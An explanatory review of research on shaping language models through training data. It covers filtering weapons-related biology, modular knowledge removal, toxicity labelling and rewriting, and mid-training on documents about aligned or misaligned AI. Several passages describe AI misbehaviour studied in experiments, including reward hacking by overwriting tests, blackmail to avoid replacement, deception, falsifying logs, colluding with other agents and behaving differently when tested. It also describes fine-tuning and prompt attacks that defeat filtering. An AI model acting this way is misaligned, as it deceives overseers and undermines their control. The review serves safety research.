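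Mid-training should dilute the effect of false documents, though it is unclear by how much. In the SDF experiments, false documents made up half of a short fine-tuning run. At 500 tokens each, 3,000 documents would be 0.0015% of a 100-billion-token mixture, and ordinary web pages in the mixture might contain the correct answer. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when claims conflict, which one a model learns depends partly on how often each appears. If so, false documents are fairly unlikely to displace a common fact but more likely to displace an obscure one, especially if a quality filter has already removed the few pages that stated it correctly.

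Giving the generator a different source page for each document would restore some independence, because the facts would then come from many authors. The developer would still have to choose reliable pages, which a filter like GPT-3's could not do.

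## What happens when harmful text is filtered out?

Quality filters can remove facts by accident, but developers also remove some text on purpose. They may want a model to lack certain knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or to avoid certain conduct, such as insulting people. Filtering has worked much better for limiting knowledge than for preventing unwanted conduct.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

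In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on 50 billion tokens.

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on the subject. If a document contains at least two of these terms, a small classifier decides whether to drop it. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so the filter adds less than 1% to the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document that contains at least two of the terms.

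The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers removed the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In another version, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

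| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Weapons-related biology, options shown | Weapons-related biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
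| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did little better than chance. Filtering barely reduced general ability, though the strictest filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

The filtered models also resisted being taught the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pretraining. Circuit breaking, one of these later protections, trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. This protection quickly wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

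A determined attacker could train for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the information. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for models whose weights anyone can download. A model that can search the web could also find the missing facts, although a person with the same search tool might not need the model.

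The team also had a language model rewrite research papers with incorrect biology, then added these documents to the mid-training data. They hoped that a model with false beliefs would be safer than one that was merely ignorant. Adding the documents was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the weapons-related questions. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models guess by making them more familiar with biological language, but did not give them a coherent set of false beliefs.

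Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained new models on what remained. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

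$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to begin with, so filtering had less room to reduce it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

They also compared six ways to detect harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what to flag, did best on synthetic test documents. But when they used it to double-check the choices of a smaller, fine-tuned classifier, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Real web pages probably differed too much from the synthetic documents for the test to predict how well the filter would work.

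### Why the filter has to cover both stages

Every filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* used filtered data in both pretraining and mid-training, so the experiment did not directly test filtering only one stage. The data does suggest that filtering one stage would not be enough.

Suppose a developer filters only the pretraining data. Research papers made up 23% of the tokens in this mid-training mixture. The most lenient filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried, which dropped a document only if the classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being relevant, still removed 2.02% of mid-training documents, compared with 0.94% in pretraining. If the dropped documents were of average length, they contained about

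$$0.0202 \times 50 \text{ billion} \approx 1 \text{ billion tokens}$$

That is more than three times as much text as the fine-tuning attack used, and mid-training also started at a learning rate 15 times as high. The attack used more concentrated material, so the two are not equivalent, but an unfiltered mid-training stage could plausibly teach the model much of what the pretraining filter had kept out.

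If the developer filters only the mid-training data, the model will already have trained on the unwanted documents, nearly 4 million of them even by the most lenient standard. The filter cannot remove what the model learned from them, and the rest of the mid-training data could make that knowledge easier to use by improving the model's general understanding of biology.

### Putting knowledge in removable modules

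Filtering produces a single model with the same knowledge for every user. A hospital laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to withhold from the public, but pretraining a separate model for each group of users would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a possible solution called GRAM, which researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

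GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. But the training program updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes entirely. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mainly in the module, which the developer can later delete. During training on general text, the program sometimes activates a random module, so that the model works well whichever modules the developer keeps.

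Roland and colleagues trained a model of 800 million weights on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The model has a separate module for each subject that can be on or off, so one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. Deleting a module removed the knowledge almost as well as leaving that subject's text out of training, and the removal held up about as well against fine-tuning on the missing subject. A method that tried to remove the knowledge after training did much worse, because fine-tuning brought most of it back.

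They measured knowledge with a compute ratio. A model that predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training has a ratio of 0.5. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the ratio for removed subjects fell as models grew, both with GRAM and with filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports that filtering works better on larger models. The larger GRAM models still predicted text on the removed subjects better than the smaller ones did, so a lower ratio does not mean that a larger model knows less.

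GRAM may work better than filtering when a classifier misses some documents. The researchers removed the labels from half of their data and had the filter treat unlabelled text as general text, which let much of the sensitive material through. GRAM kept all its modules active for unlabelled text, so the relevant module still learned much of this material. Deleting that module then left less of the sensitive knowledge in the model than filtering did. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document.

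Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary and says that no Claude model uses it. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Some dangerous skills may depend so heavily on general knowledge that neither filtering nor a module can separate the two.

### Toxicity filters and recognition

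*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering toxic text, meaning text rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a conversation, from pretraining data made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning reduced these effects but did not remove them. Filtering also lowered scores on most kinds of question answering.

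The loss of the ability to recognize harmful text matters because developers use language models to moderate forums and screen other models' answers. It could also make the model harder to correct if post-training relies on its ability to tell an insult from a criticism.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training models with one billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several methods of making each model less toxic. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on continuations of sensitive prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method reduced general ability.

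| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

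The 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment worked better on it than on the clean model. The largest difference came from steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave less toxic text than strong steering of the clean model, and increased the loss much less.

Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, but a model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

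$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If a developer steers a model 10 units away from toxicity, and the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, the model also moves 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.4, it moves only 4 units, so the developer can steer harder before damaging other abilities.

In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the patterns became more common. The evidence from the language models is less direct. On average, simple classifiers identified toxic text from the activations about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data.

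The study leaves some doubt about how far a developer should rely on this result. The models were small, and all the toxic text came from 4chan. That text was also informal conversation, and the main comparison had no model trained on the same amount of polite forum posts, so some of the benefit could come from informality instead of toxicity. Supervised fine-tuning gained less than two points from the 4chan data. Above 10% 4chan data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

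### Labelling text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep the bad text and tell the model that it is bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored every sentence for toxicity and put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. They call this conditional training. The model learns the probability of a sentence given its marker:

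$$P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{marker}, \text{earlier text})$$

When the model later writes, the developer starts it with the "good" marker, which serves as a context clue that the developer controls.

The researchers trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. They also tested filtering and three methods that change how strongly the model learns from good and bad text. Across toxicity, private information and badly formatted code, conditional training most consistently balanced avoiding bad output with keeping general ability.

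Other methods did better than conditional training in some comparisons. Filtering produced code with fewer formatting errors and, according to Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), also did better on HumanEval's programming problems. For toxicity, a method that directly lowers the probability of bad sentences was more robust to prompts designed to elicit toxic text.

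Labels reduced toxicity more when they were present from the start of training. Korbak and colleagues pretrained a model normally and then fine-tuned it on labelled text for 1.6 billion tokens, about half the length of the full run. It remained considerably more toxic than the model trained with labels throughout. This is a reason to doubt that labels added only in mid-training would work as well, although the experiment used only one small model size.

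### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm they described. It turned pages scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into articles about ethics. The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, so that a search procedure could later discard continuations likely to lead to the tag.

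They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this data, gave them the same kind of safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Before this fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The table shows how often they complied afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
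| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and ethics articles | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags | about 8% |

Training only on safe pages made the model slightly easier to misuse, which fits the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to respond to it well. The later gains are harder to attribute because the refusal conversations closely resemble the test, so part of their benefit may be practice at the tested task. The researchers also added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the table does not show the effect of each one alone.

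As with Korbak's markers, it mattered when the tags were introduced. When Maini and colleagues used warning tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tags were also in the pretraining data.

Rewriting also lost details here. One source page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a mother explains lynching to her child, and the part the paper prints mentions neither the city nor the year. The new text explains why the event was wrong but would not help a model learn when or where it happened. General benchmark scores, which rarely depend on such details, stayed about the same.

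Filtering may also make models less helpful. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its main test, on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, found no such increase.

### When to remove, label or rewrite

Removal makes most sense for precise, dangerous facts that appear in a small share of documents. Labelling those documents would be a poor substitute because, as Chen and colleagues note, the model still learns the facts and a clever prompt might extract them. A rewrite that keeps the facts has the same problem. The case for removal is strongest for downloadable models, since their developers cannot monitor use or withdraw a copy. OpenAI has reported filtering hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). However, developers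 have disclosed few details of what they remove.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for conduct because a model needs no rare facts to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. They tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on data without the toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of compliance. Both models had only 1.7 billion weights, so larger ones might behave differently.

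Labelling toxic language has better support than removing it, provided that the developer can label the text from the start of pretraining and control the label when the model is in use. For private information, removal is safer if the aim is to keep the information out of the model. A model trained on labelled text may rarely print someone's address, but it has still trained on the address.

Rewriting suits pages that present facts worth keeping in a harmful way, such as racist accounts of historical events. The developer should check that the new version keeps the names, dates and places, and could also keep a labelled copy of the original. Chen and colleagues suggest also removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers, although *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports improving a model's conduct by adding documents, with no obvious need for such a filter.

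## Do texts about AI change how a model behaves?

Language models train on a great deal of writing about AI, including stories in which a computer turns on its crew, essays on why an advanced system might deceive its developers, and papers about models that did so in tests. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that training on this text makes a model more likely to behave as the text describes, even when the writer meant it as a warning. Misalignment here means conduct that developers and users would object to, such as deceiving them, gathering power or avoiding shutdown.

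Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training on texts about misaligned AI might make models misaligned. He asked researchers to measure the effect in existing models and then compare remedies on a small scale, before an AI company applies the best ones on a large scale. He still calls the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

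### Why a model might imitate the AIs in its training data

A base model continues text in whatever voice the text suggests. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model has to predict what such a character would do, and its training data contains many AIs, some helpful and some hostile. One can write the chance of misaligned behaviour as an average over the characters $c$ that fit the prompt:

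$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{AI}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{AI})\, P(\text{misaligned} \mid c)$$

Suppose a model can play only two characters, a loyal helper that misbehaves 2% of the time and a schemer that misbehaves 90% of the time. If a prompt leads it to play the schemer 30% of the time, it misbehaves about 28% of the time overall. If training on new documents reduces that share to 5%, the model misbehaves about 6% of the time. A base model's alignment prior is this mix of good and bad behaviour when it acts as a given character.

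Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this account to finished assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They therefore recommend adding admirable AI characters to the training data. In *persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, Anthropic says it is confident that this process is an important part of how current assistants behave. It leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own and whether longer post-training will make them less like characters.

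AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* predicts that post-training will increasingly determine an AI's values, partly because reasoning training was on course to grow from 1–10% of training compute to about half by 2026. This argument is loose, since a stage's share of compute may not match how much it influences values.

### An early test with reward hacking

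*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a program's tests so they always pass. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, often reward hacks, and another in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

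They trained a Haiku base model, a small member of the Claude family, on each set. On tasks designed to elicit reward hacking, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, including attempts to overwrite tests, but some weaker effects remained. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they used an unusually large volume of text, with three passes over about 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other. The experiment shows that text describing a behavior can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary web text.

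### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied that question in *Alignment Pretraining*, working with Geodesic Research, an AI safety group in Cambridge. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. The baseline used unfiltered text. The second model used text filtered with a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI. The other two used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data in both stages. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, while the other's showed them behaving well.

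The documents were written as papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation and explained why it chose one action over the other.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the model's own. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers also generated matching documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. The researchers averaged each score over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders.

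The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns are for the same models after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with a system prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training, matching documents | After post-training, no matching documents |
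|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, with misalignment documents | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, with alignment documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

In the base models, the alignment documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents. The misalignment documents added only 6 points on the matching questions and had almost no effect on the others. Combining filtering with the alignment documents lowered the base model's rate further, from 9.2% to 4.2%, but most of that advantage disappeared after post-training.

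The baseline's 45% is hard to interpret, because a model that guessed would score 50%. If a model guesses on a fraction $g$ of the questions and chooses the misaligned action on a fraction $m$ of the rest, its score is

$$\frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,m$$

A model that guessed on 80% of the questions and chose badly on a quarter of the others would also score 45%. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position, which suggests that it was less able to choose between options based on their content. But guessing can't explain the 9% score with alignment documents, or why filtering moved the score further from 50%.

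The filter also removed much more than stories about dangerous machines. It dropped 9.3% of pretraining documents and 7.9% of mid-training documents, including anything that named a major AI company or used common machine-learning terms. The researchers made it this broad to catch all 230 examples of misaligned or hostile machines in a labelled test set. The 14-point fall could therefore come from losing technical and military articles as well as text about hostile AIs. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the fall could also be chance.

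### What remained after post-training

All four models had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by about 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, the model with alignment documents still chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline, about 9% of the time compared with 34% under the system prompt. Without the system prompt, the figures were 13% and 35%, so the prompt alone does not explain the difference.

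Post-training made the alignment model slightly worse when there was no system prompt, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety conversations, which mostly covered toxic text and dangerous requests from users, and the questions, which covered deception and power-seeking by the AI. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have narrowed the gap between the models.

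Ordinary models with better training do about as well on this test without training on alignment documents. With the same system prompt, the finished 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 7.7% and 13.3% of the time. Both also did much better on general benchmarks than the experimental models. Alignment documents may therefore help stronger models less, at least on questions this simple.

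The documents slightly reduced capability. The average score across seven benchmarks fell from 49% for the baseline to 45% with alignment documents throughout training, and to 47% with them only late in training. With alignment documents throughout, the largest drops were about 11 points each on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The model with misalignment documents throughout averaged 46%, so the drop may come from adding so much synthetic text of one kind, regardless of whether it describes aligned or misaligned AIs.

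Other tests suggest the effect is fairly narrow. Alignment documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire, but barely changed broader traits such as openness. Post-training removed most of these differences. The documents also did not consistently protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

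The researchers also tried fiction. One set of documents rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind and steadfast AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, an AI companion. Another set contained original stories about a virtuous character with a special name. Both worked much less well than the scenario documents. Many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, but these stories also resembled the test questions less, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Anthropic has also tried fictional stories in its work on teaching models its intended values.

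### Early or late

Tice and colleagues then trained versions with synthetic documents added only in mid-training, or only in a short extra stage after it, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary mid-training text. These versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the versions with synthetic documents throughout training. The table gives the rates on questions with matching documents.

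| Documents and when they were added | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Alignment, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Alignment, mid-training only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Alignment, after mid-training | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misalignment, mid-training only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
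| Misalignment, after mid-training | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Documents added late in training changed the base models most, in both directions. After post-training, the model trained with alignment documents throughout did best, though with the system prompt, the model that received them at the very end did almost as well. Adding the documents only in mid-training produced about half of the full improvement without the system prompt and about four-fifths with it. That is a good result for a tenth of the documents, and a developer can add them to an existing model without repeating pretraining.

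The finished model behaved better than the baseline when misalignment documents were present throughout training, but worse when they were added only late. Tice and colleagues compare the first result with Li and colleagues' finding that some 4chan text made a model easier to steer away from toxicity, but they have no clear explanation for the whole pattern. The model with misalignment documents throughout even improved early in mid-training, while still training on the same proportion of them.

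A later experiment gives a stronger reason to start early. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant judges the text in the first person by a written set of principles. Other models were trained with the same comments only in the last stage of pretraining. On two-option dilemmas about AI risk that the comments did not target, a model with 3 billion weights scored 19 percentage points higher when the comments were there from the start than when they came late. For a smaller model with less training, the gap was about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

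Minder and colleagues saw the gain on dilemmas only when the fine-tuning conversations had the same assistant voice as the comments. They tested only two model sizes, and the two models also had different amounts of training, so it is too early to say that the advantage of starting early keeps growing. Comments added late in training did not improve results on the dilemmas, whereas Tice and colleagues' late documents had a large effect on results for their own questions. This may be because articles about rogue AIs resemble a test about rogue AIs much more than comments on ordinary web pages do.

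### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

None of these models had gone through the long RL that current reasoning models receive. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI added that step in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misalignment documents. A third copy received neither set.

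The researchers then gave all three copies the same supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The three finished models had similar general ability.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on alignment documents did best and the one trained on misalignment documents did worst, as expected. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

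The pattern changed on seven tests that involved written answers. These included conversations from real ChatGPT use that tend to produce deception, a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who plans to replace it, and a benchmark of difficult choices about human well-being. Models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the baseline on every test, and the two kinds usually scored about the same. Models trained on the alignment documents did better on the blackmail test, but those trained on the misalignment documents did better on the well-being benchmark.

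The models' averages did not differ significantly on agentic tests, in which a model takes a series of actions. These tests covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The model trained on alignment documents did best at not falsifying logs or colluding with other agents, but worst on a task that involved checking long documents.

OpenAI describes the results as negative overall, since the documents did not meaningfully improve alignment in the settings it cares about. The team that made the documents was more optimistic in its reply, pointing out that the effect on similar questions persisted through heavy RL, and that chat behaviour and results on some agentic tests closest to the documents improved. The team had also made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better documents might have a larger effect.

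The reply is right that this was a test of one dataset. OpenAI itself suggests trying demonstrations of good behaviour, reasoning about a written specification, inserting the data earlier and using more than 340 million tokens. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) varies the amount of data from 1 million to 1 billion tokens before further fine-tuning. But the disappointing agentic results matter more than the good results on questions, because an agent can do harm that a model answering multiple-choice questions can't.

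### Character or salience

In OpenAI's chat tests, stories about bad AIs usually didn't make the model behave worse, which suggests that it doesn't simply imitate the AIs in its documents. OpenAI suggests that stories about good and bad AIs both make alignment more salient, meaning that the model represents the subject more clearly and uses it more readily. RL might then teach good behaviour more efficiently, because the model already distinguishes clearly between honest and deceptive conduct. The reply accepts that salience probably accounts for most of the effect in OpenAI's experiment, and that the choice of a character accounts for less.

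Some earlier results fit this explanation. In the largest model Hu and colleagues tested, documents about an honest Claude reduced reward hacking but raised the share of answers containing reasoning about how to maximise reward from 0.5% to 2.2%. Documents about a cheating Claude raised that share to 7.3%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on the honest Claude documents learned the reasoning about reward from claims that following the user's intent is the best way to earn it. Tice and colleagues' model that was given misalignment documents throughout training also behaved better than the baseline after post-training.

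Salience alone cannot explain the rest of the evidence. When Tice and colleagues added misalignment documents late in training, their finished models did worse than the baseline, making misaligned choices about 42% of the time with the system prompt. Filtering out most AI text should have made the subject less salient, yet it lowered the rate of misaligned choices. Whether the documents show aligned or misaligned AI seems to matter when the test closely resembles them, and much less elsewhere.

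Another limitation of OpenAI's experiment is that its baseline had no extra documents, so the improvement in chat could come from additional training on articles and stories about any subject. A fourth copy of the model, trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject such as hospital management, would test this. A fifth copy, trained on neutral descriptions of how AI systems work, would show whether the model needs examples of moral choices or just more text about AI.

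### How much the questions measure

Tice and colleagues' questions have an obvious right answer. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, and misalignment scores also rose sharply in models that the researchers had deliberately made misaligned. But because the right answer is obvious, a model can do well by picking the option that sounds responsible. In real work, a model has to notice a conflict without being given two actions to choose from, and may have to give up something it is trying to achieve.

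The training documents also overlap heavily with the questions. About 2,800 documents were written around each matching question, so a low rate on those questions is close to the result of practicing for the test. The textbook questions are a better check, and the improvement from 40% to 6% suggests that the base model learned more than specific answers. However, the same model wrote them in the same format about many of the same dangers, so they are still close to the training material. In OpenAI's tests, which differed more from the training material, the advantage of good examples over bad ones mostly disappeared.

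Another possibility is that the documents teach models to recognise tests. Many describe an AI deciding whether to report a flaw, hide its abilities or behave differently when nobody is watching, situations that safety researchers build into evaluations. A model trained on thousands of these documents might behave well in an evaluation because it looks like a test, but differently in ordinary use. OpenAI raised this possibility but did not measure it. It also warned that making misalignment more salient could make a model harder to monitor.

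## Can documents about intended values improve later alignment training?

Developers teach an assistant how to behave mainly by training it on examples of good responses, but different motives can produce the same response. Suppose one example shows an assistant noticing that it overcharged a customer and telling her. A model trained on this example may learn to be honest about its mistakes, or it may learn to report only the mistakes that an auditor would find anyway. The difference would appear only when the model later handles an invoice that no auditor will check.

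More examples of this kind don't help. Let $H$ be the honest motive, $A$ the fear of an audit and $D$ the training examples. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid A)} \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(A)}$$

If both motives predict the examples equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and fine-tuning doesn't change the odds. Odds of 1 to 3 are still 1 to 3 after ten thousand such examples. If documents first raise the odds to 3 to 1, they stay at 3 to 1 through the same examples, and the model is probably honest. A neural network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but this is roughly why some developers now train on documents about values and the reasons for them before fine-tuning on examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* adds a second reason, which is that no set of examples covers every situation a model will meet.

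### From a specification to documents

Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) call their version of this idea model spec mid-training. It starts from a model specification, or constitution, the developer's written account of how its model should behave and why. The developer splits the specification into values and facts, then has a language model write many documents that each support a few of them. For example, a specification might require the assistant to admit its mistakes because people can only fix errors they know about. The documents might then include a trade-magazine article about a bookkeeping firm, a podcast transcript and an internal memo, all describing an assistant that admits its mistakes for that reason.

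Researchers first train a base model on the documents with ordinary next-token prediction, then apply supervised fine-tuning on examples of the intended behavior (alignment fine-tuning). To measure what the documents add, they compare this model with one fine-tuned on the same examples but not trained on the documents.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic generates documents about the constitution of its assistant, Claude. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, then splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. It drafts several documents of each subtype together so that they differ. A fresh copy of Claude then reviews and rewrites each draft while referring to the constitution. Anthropic instructs Claude not to invent facts about the constitution or the wider world, and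 to make sure any quotation from Claude fits the constitution. Anthropic also asks for some neutral or critical documents, since real writing about a constitution would not all be praise.

Drafts also need checking. In a similar pipeline for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a judge model and mechanical checks rejected about a fifth of the documents for faults such as misstating a rule or copying its wording.

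### One preference, two explanations

Li and colleagues tested whether documents could determine what a model learns from identical examples. Their fine-tuning examples expressed a preference for cream cheese. One set of documents tied this preference to affordability, and the other tied it to America. After the same fine-tuning, the two models' broader values differed in line with the documents.

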